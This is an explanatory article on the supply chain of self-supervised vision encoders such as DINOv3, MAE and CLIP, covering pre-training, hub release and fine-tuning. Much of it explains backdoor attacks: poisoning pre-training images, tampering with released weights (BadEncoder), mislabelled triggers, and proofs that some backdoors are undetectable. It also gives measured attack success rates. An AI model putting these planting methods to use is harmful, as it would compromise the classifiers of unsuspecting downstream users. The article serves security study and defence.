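# The supply chain of self-supervised vision models: pre-training, release on public hubs and fine-tuning

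## How a self-supervised image encoder reaches its users

A self-supervised image encoder is a neural network that learns from unlabelled images to turn a picture into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Pictures of two different dogs should get similar vectors, while pictures of a dog and a bridge should get dissimilar ones. A much smaller program can then work from these vectors instead of the pixels. So people who want to sort medical scans, road signs or satellite photographs usually download an encoder that a large organisation has already trained, rather than train a vision system from scratch. They then add a small classifier of their own, which needs few labelled examples.

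Fine-tuning a published encoder saves a great deal of money and creates a supply chain. Anyone who relies on the finished classifier also relies on images they have never seen, a training run they could not afford to repeat, and files that several parties may have handled.

### Four parties and three phases

*Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) splits the supply chain into three phases. In the pre-training phase, a model owner, typically a company with a lot of computing power, trains the encoder on images from data donors. In the release phase, the owner uploads the encoder to a model hub, a public site where anyone can find and download models; Hugging Face is the best known. In the downstream phase, a downstream owner downloads the encoder, attaches a small classifier called a head, and trains it on their own labelled images.

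Shen and colleagues use "donors" to mean people who post pictures on the internet, which the model owner then scrapes. The word is misleading because "donated" data is usually collected by the model owner, and most donors never learn of it.

Each party sees only part of what the others do. Donors know little beyond their own pictures, and cannot tell whether a picture entered the training set or what effect it had there. Shen and colleagues assume that a malicious donor controls a small fraction of the pre-training images and does not know the training settings. The model owner has the images, the code and the intermediate versions of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). But with a billion images, software does the selecting and people can inspect only samples. The owner also does not know what strangers will later build with the model.

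The hub's operators hold the files and can see which account uploaded them, but ordinarily have no pre-training images to check them against. The downstream owner has all of the encoder's weights and can run it on any picture, but cannot tell from the weights how it was trained. They also may not know who last handled the file. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) point out in *BadEncoder* that a third party can take a clean encoder, alter it and republish it, for instance on GitHub.

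### Learning without labels

Supervised training compares a network's output with a label that a person wrote. Self-supervised training has no labels, so it compares the output with a target derived from the images themselves. Methods differ mainly in how they derive this target.

Contrastive learning finds it in pairs. SimCLR, a popular contrastive method, starts from a batch of *N* images and makes two altered versions of each by random cropping, blurring and similar operations, which gives 2*N* altered images. Two versions of the same image form a positive pair, and versions of different images form negative pairs. The encoder turns each version into a feature vector, and a small extra network turns the feature vector into a second list of numbers, *z*. (The literature calls this extra network a projection head. It exists to compute the loss and is not the classifier head that a downstream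 owner attaches.) For a positive pair (*i*, *j*), Jia and colleagues give the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)},\qquad s_{ik}=\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the vectors for the two versions of one image, and $z_k$ runs over the whole batch. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and exp is the exponential function. The sum covers every *k* from 1 to 2*N* except *i*, so the formula never compares a version with itself. Training adds up the loss over all positive pairs and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

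A batch of two images illustrates the formula. There are four altered versions, and each is compared with its partner from the same photograph and the two versions of the other photograph. If all three similarities are equal, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is about 1.10. If the partner's similarity is 0.9 and the other two are 0.1, with $\tau$ = 0.5, the fraction rises to about 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. In effect, the network has to pick which of the other three versions came from the same photograph.

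Masked image modelling takes its training targets from hidden parts of an image. The masked autoencoder, or MAE, cuts an image into square patches and hides 75% of them at random. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the encoder receives 49 of them. A second network, the decoder, uses the encoder's output to predict the pixels of the other 147, and the loss measures the difference between the predicted and real pixels. Related methods predict a more abstract description of each hidden patch instead. After pre-training, the downstream owner discards the decoder and keeps the encoder, as Shen and colleagues describe.

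The DINO family, which Meta developed, uses self-distillation. Distillation means training one network, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher; here the teacher is a slowly changing copy of the student. Both networks process crops of the same picture, some large and some small, and the student learns to produce from a small crop what the teacher produces from a large one. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) describes how the two halves differ: gradient descent updates the student, while the teacher follows as an exponential moving average,

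$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for a network's weights and *m* is a number slightly below 1. There is an obvious way to cheat at this exercise, which is to give every picture the same output. Methods of this kind therefore add terms that push the outputs for different pictures apart.

OpenAI's CLIP is a closely related model that learns from 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. In a batch of *N* pairs, training raises the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowers that of the *N*(*N* − 1) false ones. Because both encoders map to the same vector space, a user can classify images without any labelled examples. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a stop sign", and picks the class whose sentence is closest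 to the image in that space. Jia and colleagues count CLIP as self-supervised, while others call it weakly supervised because a caption is a kind of loose label. The disagreement matters little for the supply chain, because people also download these encoders and build classifiers on them.

### Attaching a head

The simplest head is a single linear layer. If the encoder outputs a vector *h* of *d* numbers and the task has *c* classes, the head computes *Wh* + *b*, where *W* is a *c* × *d* table of weights and *b* holds one number per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest result. Downstream owners then have to decide how much of the encoder to leave unchanged.

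In linear probing, users train only the head's parameters, *W* and *b*, and leave the encoder unchanged. In full fine-tuning, they train the head and all the encoder's weights. Low-rank adaptation, an intermediate option, keeps a large *d* × *d* weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction *BA*, so the network uses $W_0 + BA$. *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *d*, with *r* small, so users train 2*dr* parameters for that matrix instead of $d^2$.

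This worked count uses Meta's DINOv3 ViT-L encoder. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and L stands for large. The encoder has 307 million parameters according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images. *RootQuantV2* (2026), which applies the same encoder to photographs of plant roots, gives its feature width as 1,024 and its depth as 24 blocks. The count assumes that the task has ten classes and that the low-rank version uses *r* = 8 on two square matrices in each block.

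| Method | What changes | Trained parameters | Compared with the encoder's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Head only: 1,024 × 10 + 10 | 10,250 | 0.003% |
| Low-rank adaptation | Head, plus 24 × 2 × (2 × 1,024 × 8) | 796,682 | 0.26% |
| Full fine-tuning | Head and whole encoder | about 307,010,000 | 100% |

The released sizes of DINOv3 that *A Patch is More Than a Token* (2026) uses have feature widths from 384 to 1,280, so the head is a tiny share of the total. Linear probing, in the first row, is the most worrying method for anyone concerned about what a downloaded encoder contains, because it leaves every encoder weight unchanged in the finished product. The practice is not unusual, and Meta's researchers kept DINOv3 frozen for nearly all of their own evaluations and advertise it as a model that needs no fine-tuning. In *RootQuantV2*, which adds low-rank and other adapters to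 a frozen encoder, unfreezing the top blocks brought no improvement.

### DINOv3 from Instagram to the user

DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, is a good example to follow through the whole supply chain because Meta documented much of it. It is the third generation of DINO models. According to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, the first DINO models had about 80 million parameters and were trained on a million images, while DINOv2 had about a billion parameters and was trained on 142 million images.

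Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that they started with roughly 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2 to compute a feature vector for each image, grouped the vectors into clusters at five levels (from 200 million clusters at the bottom to 25,000 at the top), and sampled to cover the clusters evenly. This left 1,689 million images, about one in ten. They then added images from the same pool that resembled those in certain chosen datasets, along with several public research collections, including ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Their description of the data collection mentions Instagram's content moderation but no step for asking the people who posted the images for permission.

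Selecting the training images greatly improved the encoder's results. In a shorter training run, an encoder trained on the raw pool scored 70.1 on iNaturalist 2021, a test of recognising species, and 63.3 on a test of finding matching photographs of Paris landmarks. Training on the selected mixture raised these scores to 87.0 and 85.9. Because the selection used DINOv2 to measure how similar images are, errors in those measurements could affect DINOv3's training set, even though DINOv3 contains none of DINOv2's weights.

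The resulting model has 6.7 billion parameters, usually rounded to 7 billion. Training ran for a million steps of 4,096 images each. An encoder of this type produces one vector for the whole picture and one for each patch, and tasks such as outlining objects depend on the patch vectors. After about 200,000 steps, ImageNet accuracy kept rising but performance on outlining fell, because unrelated patches were getting similar vectors.

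The remedy, which the team calls Gram anchoring, goes back to an earlier version of the model whose patch vectors were still good. Write $X_S$ for the table of patch vectors that the current student gives an image, each scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ for the same table from the earlier model. The product $X X^\top$ then lists the similarity of every patch to every other, and the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\| X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\|_F^2$$

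the sum of squared differences between the two lists. The vectors themselves remain free to move as long as their similarities to one another stay put. On ADE20k, a test in which the model labels every pixel, the best variant raised the score from 50.3 to 55.7, and ImageNet accuracy hardly moved (88.2 to 88.0).

Few people run the 7-billion-parameter model, and most users get a smaller student model instead. Siméoni and colleagues used the large model as a fixed teacher for vision transformers with 21 million to about 800 million parameters, and Meta also distilled it into ConvNeXt models, an older style of network that suits small devices. In September 2025, Hugging Face listed about 502,000 recent downloads of the ViT-L student and 27,900 of its teacher. The downloaded file is therefore usually the product of two training runs, one to train the teacher on Instagram pictures and another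 to distill the student, although the phrase "trained on 1.7 billion images" suggests only one.

Meta announced the release of DINOv3 on 14 August 2025. According to Meta's *DINOv3* (2025), the release included the training code, the trained encoders, some ready-made heads and the distillation procedure. It does not list the pre-training images, so outsiders can study the training method but cannot repeat it on the same data. The announcement also describes how the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, uses a DINOv3 model trained on satellite and aerial images to measure tree cover. In one region of Kenya, the average error in canopy height fell from 4.1 metres with DINOv2 to 1.2 metres with DINOv3. The measurements help to automate climate-finance payments.

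Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) grants a free, worldwide right to use, change and redistribute the models, including commercially. Anyone who redistributes them must include the licence, and researchers must acknowledge DINOv3 in their publications. The licence prohibits military, nuclear and espionage uses, as well as reverse engineering. Meta supplies everything "as is", without warranty, and users are solely responsible for deciding whether the models suit their purpose. The 14 August version requires redistributors to display "Built with DINOv3" prominently, but Meta removed this requirement in the version last updated on 19 August, a copy of which is stored with the weights in another repository.

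Meta gates its own DINOv3 repositories on Hugging Face, according to the page of a third-party conversion, Hugging Face's *dinov3-vitl16-pretrain-lvd1689m*. Users have to accept the licence before downloading. Transformers, Hugging Face's main software library for running models, supported DINOv3 on the day of the announcement, going by the date in Hugging Face's *DINOv3* (2025). The library timm (PyTorch Image Models) added support on 17 September and released version 1.0.20 with the new models four days later, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2025). Timm's maintainer adapted the models to the library's own code and uploaded converted weights to timm's account. A downstream owner who loads DINOv3 through timm therefore gets a conversion, which should be faithful, rather than the file Meta published. Other users have uploaded their own copies, including at least one copy of a copy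 on Hugging Face.

By late 2026 DINOv3 had many newer rivals but no clear successor. Image-text encoders were slightly better at plain classification from the start. *Meta's DINOv3 Gets an Updated Loss Term and Improved Vision Performance* gives 88.4% on ImageNet for DINOv3, 89.1% for Google's SigLIP 2 and 89.3% for Meta's own PE-core. DINOv3 led on tasks that depend on patch vectors, and newer work has tried to beat it on those. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026), from July, introduced LingBot-Vision, which has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 161 million images, a tenth as many as DINOv3. *CODI* (2026), from October, reports a training method that beats Gram anchoring by 2.9 points on pixel labelling, though in a comparison between small models. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026), from November, still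 presents DINOv3 as the most recent step in its line.

Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, distilled their encoder from three teachers, including Meta's DINOv3, which it also competes with. Anyone who downloads C-RADIOv4 therefore depends on Meta's data and training, even if they download nothing from Meta.

### What a model repository contains

A repository on a hub is a folder with a history of changes. The repository for timm's version of the largest DINOv3 model, *vit_7b_patch16_dinov3.lvd1689m* on Hugging Face, contains a description for human readers, the licence, a 668-byte configuration file, a 26.9-gigabyte weights file and one small housekeeping file. The weights file is that large because it holds about 6.7 billion numbers at four bytes each. The configuration file names the architecture and its settings, which software on the user's machine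 uses to build the network before loading the weights. The code that builds the network normally comes from a library such as Transformers or timm rather than from the repository.

The library is therefore also part of the supply chain. In September 2026, timm corrected how certain DINOv3 configurations handle patch positions. According to PyPI's *PyTorch Image Models* (2026), this changed those configurations' outputs, so the same weights gave different feature vectors before and after the update. Some repositories also include their own Python code, usually because the architecture is too new for the standard libraries. Transformers runs this code only if the user enables an option, and the uploader's code then runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions.

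A weights file can also contain hidden code. Many older checkpoints (the saved files that hold a model's weights) use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call functions, so loading a pickle file from a stranger can run that stranger's code. The safetensors format prevents this because its files contain only the weights and a header giving the name, shape and number type of each block of weights, none of which can run. Developers have also restricted what can be loaded from pickle files. Since March 2026, timm has by default accepted only weights and a short list of harmless object types from them.

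The safetensors format prevents a weights file from running code on the computer that loads it, but a valid file can still contain encoder weights that someone has tampered with.

### Backdoors

Researchers have studied backdoors more than any other kind of tampering in this setting. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a picture. A backdoored classifier *f* labels an ordinary picture *x* about as well as a clean classifier does, but it assigns *x* ⊕ *t*, the same picture with the trigger added, to a target class *y*\* that the attacker picked, whatever *x* shows. In Jia and colleagues' example of a traffic-sign classifier, *y*\* could be "stop sign".

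Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on pictures without the trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class. An ASR means little without a baseline, which is the same share measured on a clean model. If a clean ten-class model's predictions on triggered pictures are spread evenly across the classes, it assigns one in ten of those pictures to the target class, and a large patch that covers part of the object can raise that share.

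An encoder by itself has no classes, so the definition must be adapted before it applies to one. An attacker can change the feature vectors that the encoder produces. If the altered encoder gives every picture containing the trigger nearly the same vector as a real stop sign, a head trained to recognise stop signs will classify all of those pictures as stop signs, even though the person who trained the head used clean data and did nothing wrong.

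An attacker can introduce such behaviour in any of the three phases, and needs different knowledge in each. Shen and colleagues assume that a malicious donor can manipulate some pre-training images, which is known as poisoning. These images have no labels to falsify, so the donor adds the trigger only to pictures of the target class and relies on the encoder to learn the pattern as part of that class's appearance. An attacker in the release phase, either the model owner or someone who republishes the encoder, changes the weights directly but has not seen the downstream data. In the downstream phase, an attacker can add wrongly labelled pictures with the trigger to the classifier's training set, and needs to know nothing about the encoder or its pre-training images.

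## What theory says about inheriting an encoder's behaviour

A short calculation shows when a head trained on clean data inherits the behaviour of an altered encoder.

### A linear head on a frozen encoder

Write *h*(*x*) for the feature vector that the encoder gives picture *x*. Let *r*, the reference image, be an ordinary picture of the target class *y*, such as a stop sign. Let *u* be a picture of something else with the trigger added. Suppose the encoder places the two within a distance *e* of each other:

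$$\|h(u)-h(r)\| \le e$$

A linear head gives each class *k* the score $w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k$, where $w_k$ is the row of *W* for that class. Its margin for *y* over *k* is the difference between the two scores:

$$m_k(x) = (w_y-w_k)\cdot h(x) + b_y - b_k$$

The head predicts *y* when this margin is positive for every other class *k*. Subtracting the margin on *r* from the margin on *u* cancels the *b* terms and leaves

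$$|m_k(u)-m_k(r)| = |(w_y-w_k)\cdot(h(u)-h(r))| \le \|w_y-w_k\|\,e$$

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths.

Suppose the head scores "stop sign" above "speed limit" by a margin of 3.0 on the reference image, the weight difference has norm 2, and the distance *e* is 0.5. The margin can change by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1, so it is at least 2.0 on the triggered picture, and the head still scores "stop sign" higher, whatever the picture shows. The guarantee holds only while *e* is below 3.0 / 2 = 1.5, the distance from *h*(*r*) to the boundary between the two classes.

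This result depends on the head classifying the reference image correctly. If the head classifies it as a yield sign, triggered images will tend to be classified as yield signs too. This is why the BadEncoder attack of Jia and colleagues also keeps the reference images' feature vectors close to those from the clean encoder. The condition must also hold against every rival class. If "yield" scored only 0.8 below "stop sign" on the reference image, with the same norm and distance, it could score higher than "stop sign" on a triggered image.

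Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved the same inequality to find out when a small disturbance to a picture leaves its label unchanged, which in their setting is the desired outcome. The bound was conservative in their experiments. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and a linear head for CIFAR-10, only 13.4% of test images met the condition, and all of those kept their label under attack, but the classifier was correct under attack on 42.2% of images. A backdoor can likewise work on many pictures for which the bound gives no guarantee.

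A distance of 0.5 between two feature vectors means little unless we know their lengths. If both have length 1, their cosine similarity is 0.875, and if both have length 30, it is more than 0.999. If the distance is exactly zero, no head that works only from the feature vectors, linear or not, can tell the two pictures apart. For small but nonzero distances, the theorems of Nern and colleagues cover only linear heads. A similar bound holds for a nonlinear head if we know a limit on how fast its margins change as the feature vector moves.

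### When training changes the encoder

Full fine-tuning changes *h* itself. Call the encoder $h_0$ before fine-tuning and $h_1$ after it. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|h_1(u)-h_1(r)\| \le e + \|h_1(u)-h_0(u)\| + \|h_1(r)-h_0(r)\|$$

so the distance between the two pictures grows by at most the sum of how far training moves each feature vector. The earlier bound then applies with this new distance and the fine-tuned head's own weights and margins.

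Suppose training moves each vector in the example by 0.3, and the new head still has a margin of 3.0 and a weight difference of norm 2. The distance is then at most 1.1 and the margin changes by at most 2.2, so the backdoor survives. If each vector moves by 1.0, the distance could reach 2.5 and the backdoor is no longer guaranteed to survive. It may still do so, because the vectors remain 0.5 apart if both move by 1.0 in the same direction. To remove the fault, training has to separate the two vectors or change how the head treats them. Clean training pictures put little pressure on the model to do either, because they contain no trigger and the loss therefore never measures where *u* ends up.

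Nern and colleagues studied small disturbances rather than planted triggers, and found that full fine-tuning could either reduce or increase robustness. They measured how far, on average, the worst small disturbance to an image moves its feature vector. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, this distance was 0.98 with the encoder frozen (linear probing) and 8.93 after full fine-tuning, and accuracy under attack fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. For an ImageNet encoder on pictures of clothing, full fine-tuning cut the distance from 53.2 to 9.0 and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 63.5%. The distance measured on the original encoder predicted robustness after linear probing but not after full fine-tuning.

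### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Anyone who knows the trigger can check an encoder for a backdoor by comparing a few feature vectors. The downstream owner doesn't know the trigger, so they have to look for signs of tampering in the model's behaviour or weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this search is computationally infeasible in some settings.

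Their definition compares two training procedures. An honest one produces a classifier *F*, and a dishonest one produces a classifier *F′* together with a secret key that lets its holder change the prediction for an input by altering the input slightly. A detector *D* examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time,

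$$\left|\Pr[D(F)=1]-\Pr[D(F')=1]\right|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter, roughly the size of the secret, grows. With query access, the detector may only submit inputs and see the outputs. With full access it gets the architecture and all the weights.

| Detector's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
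| Full access | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Full access | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | The planted clique problem is hard |

The query-access proof uses digital signatures, which can be built from one-way functions. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography needs them. The dishonest trainer adds a check to the model that overrides its prediction when the input contains a valid signature. Without the signing key, no efficient search will find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. But someone who reads the weights may find the check, and the downstream owner of a published encoder has the weights. The theorem therefore matters more for models that a company keeps on its own servers.

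The proof for cosine units, a method known as random Fourier features, comes closer to the supply chain. The classifier is

$$F(x)=\mathrm{sign}\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random, keeps them fixed and trains only the weights $w_i$. This is linear probing on a frozen encoder that was never pre-trained. A dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution, in which the dot product of each $g_i$ with one secret vector *s* is very close to half an odd number. Adding *s* to an input then shifts the phase of every cosine by about an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign. The weighted sum therefore changes sign too, whatever the trained weights are, unless the original sum was too close to zero. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems of the kind that post-quantum cryptography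 relies on.

In this construction, the trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who demanded proof that the training ran correctly would still miss the backdoor unless they also controlled the source of randomness.

With ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, the dishonest trainer makes the random weights vary slightly more in one secret direction. Detecting that direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which is hard if finding a planted clique (a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network) is hard. This backdoor can only turn negative predictions into positive ones.

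Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any network of threshold units has an equivalent, a few times larger, that gradient descent never changes. The larger network runs three copies of the original and takes a majority vote, so a small change to any single weight has no effect on the output and every gradient is zero. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of fine-tuning, but an owner would notice that fine-tuning did nothing.

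### The gap between the theorems and trained vision transformers

Neither full-access theorem applies to an encoder like DINOv3. Both concern a single hidden layer that stays random, whereas DINOv3's ViT-L has 24 blocks, all of them trained. Training adds a further difficulty, because proving that altered weights look like clean ones requires knowing how clean weights are distributed. Random layers follow a Gaussian by design, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has a formula for trained networks. The 2022 theorems therefore leave open whether a backdoor in a trained vision transformer can escape every efficient detector.

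According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the secret key to the lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. If so, the theorem proves that the backdoor is hidden, but not that the key gives its owner an advantage.

Three papers from 2026 try to narrow the gap. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, can be undetectable even to someone with full access to the model, assuming sparse PCA is computationally hard. The construction changes only the fully connected layers after the encoder. Replacing those layers with a newly trained head removes the backdoor, so the theorem concerns people who download finished classifiers.

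Choudhary and colleagues' notion of a clean model is also open to dispute. They add random noise to the layers they alter, and prove that no efficient detector can tell the result from a clean model with the same kind of noise. They defend this comparison by arguing that, under a condition on the margins, the noisy clean model makes the same predictions as the original, so a sound detector must accept it. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such noisy weights. This matters in practice because a hub could reject every model whose weights show this noise, and would turn away few honest models if honest publishers rarely add any.

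Eggen and colleagues alter a trained layer without adding noise, and they conjecture but do not prove that the change is undetectable. In their tests, backdoored vision transformers assigned between 87% and 100% of triggered pictures to the target class, but the rates for clean models varied widely. For one pair of blood cell types, the clean model assigned none of the triggered pictures to the target class and the backdoored model assigned 89%. For cars relabelled as trucks, the figures were 91% and 95%, so the trigger alone had nearly the same effect as the trigger with the backdoor. The altered weights end up in the output layer, which a downstream owner normally replaces.

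Bogdanov and colleagues place their backdoor in the first layer of a deep network, and their guarantee of undetectability holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. The backdoor's key is a vector *z* such that *x* and *x* + *z* get nearly the same output for every input *x*. No efficient algorithm can find such a pair without *z*. The inheritance bound requires this closeness between outputs, so a linear head would tend to give both inputs the same label. However, the backdoor does not send every triggered picture to one chosen class.

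The proof requires a frozen random first layer that compresses its input, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. If the first layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, a detector's advantage is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a bound of about 0.1, so the backdoor is well hidden only when the compression is strong. The first layer of DINOv3's ViT-L is trained, and it expands each patch from 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values to a vector of 1,024 numbers.

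### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a backdoor can be impossible to detect, a defender might try to make it harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from self-correcting programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo *n* is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *v*, use the program to compute *x* + *v* and *y* − *v*, and then use it again to add the two results. Each of the three computations has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with fresh values of *v* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never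 learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

Like a program with occasional errors, a backdoored classifier is right on most inputs, and the defender can check this with a few labelled examples. Because the attacker chooses the input where the classifier fails, the defender queries it at random points and uses those answers to work out the correct answer at the chosen input. This requires a known rule relating the answers at different points, and the proofs cover only a few such rules.

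One method works when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input values. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input, extrapolates from the model's answers at those points to estimate the answer at the input, repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The number of queries does not depend on the number of input values *n*, but the basic version greatly magnifies the model's errors. It guarantees an error below δ only if the model is accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so an error below 0.1 would require a model accurate to about 0.00000003. An improved version requires less accuracy if the noise in the true labels is harmless. A similar result holds for polynomials.

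The 2024 paper gives a method for rebuilding the whole model when its inputs are made of bits. The method applies when the true labels are close to a function whose nonzero Fourier coefficients are all large, such as a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the model to learn which coefficients matter, then estimates their values from fresh labelled data. The rebuilt model is essentially independent of the attacker's choices.

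These guarantees rest on assumptions about the task rather than the suspect model, and photographs do not satisfy them. The proofs for linear functions and for bits assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a simple set, and whether a picture shows a stop sign is far from a linear function of its pixels. The definitions also require correct answers to recover. An encoder alone has none, because many different sets of feature vectors work equally well, so the method would have to be applied to the finished classifier.

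A simpler defence, analysed by Goldwasser and colleagues in their 2022 paper, does work without such a rule. It averages a model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input, which neutralises backdoors whose triggers are much smaller than the noise, provided the true answer varies smoothly with the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger or, according to the 2024 paper, corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input. Raising the noise to cover larger triggers makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures.

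## One experiment across all three phases of the chain

The proofs don't establish how easily someone can plant or find a backdoor in a trained vision transformer, so researchers have had to measure both. In October 2022, Shen and colleagues attacked the supply chain at each of its three phases and tested three existing defences. Their experiment is now dated. It predates DINOv2 and covers only two encoders, both trained by masked image modelling.

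### What each attacker can reach

Shen and colleagues number the attacks from the end of the chain to its start. A Type I attacker has access to the downstream owner's labelled data, a Type II attacker to the released weights, and a Type III attacker to the unlabelled pre-training images.

Type I uses the oldest method, mislabelled pictures with a trigger, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg used in *BadNets* (2017). In tests on handwritten digits, one bright pixel in the corner could make the network classify any digit as any other, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of pictures. A road-sign detector misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a trigger about the size of a sticky note. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it.

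Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored detector of American traffic signs on clean Swedish signs. The resulting detector's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary pictures but 61.6% on pictures containing the backdoor's trigger. A detector built the same way from a model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. They also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained models. Twenty-two entries listed no checksum, a short fingerprint that lets users verify a download. Another model's checksum did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on that model mentioned the mismatch.

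In *BadNets* the attacker trains the whole network. The Type I attacker has less power, because the downstream owner does the training and the attacker controls only some of the labelled images.

For Type II, Shen and colleagues used the BadEncoder method of Jia and colleagues, with a truck as the reference image. The attacker has to guess a class that the downstream data will contain.

The target class for Type III was aeroplanes. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Saha, Tejankar and colleagues had pasted one trigger at a random place on each poisoned picture. Shen and colleagues tried that version and another with nine copies of the trigger.

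The two encoders were MAE and the context autoencoder (CAE), which predicts abstract codes for the hidden patches instead of pixels. Types I and II started from public versions pre-trained on ImageNet. Type III required pre-training from scratch, and the team used only 20 ImageNet classes to save computing. The downstream tasks were CIFAR10 and STL10, with ten classes each, and CIFAR100, with 100. The 20-class ImageNet subset was an extra test for Type III. All the classifiers used linear probing.

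### Success rates and their baselines

Each cell gives the ASR in per cent, with the baseline ASR from a clean model in brackets.

| Attack | Encoder | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | MAE | 99.62 (10.00) | 98.74 (1.00) | 97.40 (10.00) |
| Type I | CAE | 99.58 (11.68) | 98.64 (0.69) | 97.99 (9.95) |
| Type II | MAE | 96.48 (10.00) | 67.57 (1.00) | 99.18 (10.00) |
| Type II | CAE | 90.01 (11.68) | 66.34 (0.69) | 95.88 (9.95) |
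| Type III, one trigger | MAE | 53.04 (50.21) | 19.75 (4.34) | 28.88 (15.10) |
| Type III, one trigger | CAE | 26.58 (28.29) | 8.61 (6.05) | 12.46 (11.68) |
| Type III, nine triggers | MAE | 98.89 (57.04) | 19.44 (1.84) | 97.74 (17.51) |
| Type III, nine triggers | CAE | 51.95 (34.54) | 14.14 (8.97) | 15.66 (12.53) |

The paper's abstract gives the three MAE results on CIFAR10 as 99.62%, 96.48% and 98.89%. In the Type III test, poisoning added about 42 points, compared with nearly 90 for Type I, because the clean model already assigned 57.04% of triggered pictures to the target class.

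Another way to allow for the baseline is to count only the pictures that a clean model would have put in some other class. If the pictures already in the target class stay there, the share of the rest that the attack moves is

$$\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{baseline}}{100-\text{baseline}}$$

For nine triggers on MAE, this is 97% on both CIFAR10 and STL10, so the attack was strong despite the high baseline. For CAE, it is 27% on CIFAR10 and under 4% on STL10. The claim that pre-training attacks compromise masked image modelling therefore holds for only one of the two encoders tested, MAE.

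It is unclear why the baseline on CIFAR10 was so high. The weakness of an encoder trained on only 20 classes doesn't seem to explain it. The clean encoder classified 68.98% of ordinary CIFAR10 pictures correctly, against 87.73% for the public MAE, but it was no more accurate on STL10 (65.58%), where the baseline was only 17.51%. The Type I and II baselines for MAE are also odd because they are exactly 10.00%, 1.00% and 10.00%, as if predictions were spread evenly over the classes. They look more like assumed values than measurements, but this hardly affects the conclusions because the CAE baselines are close to the same values.

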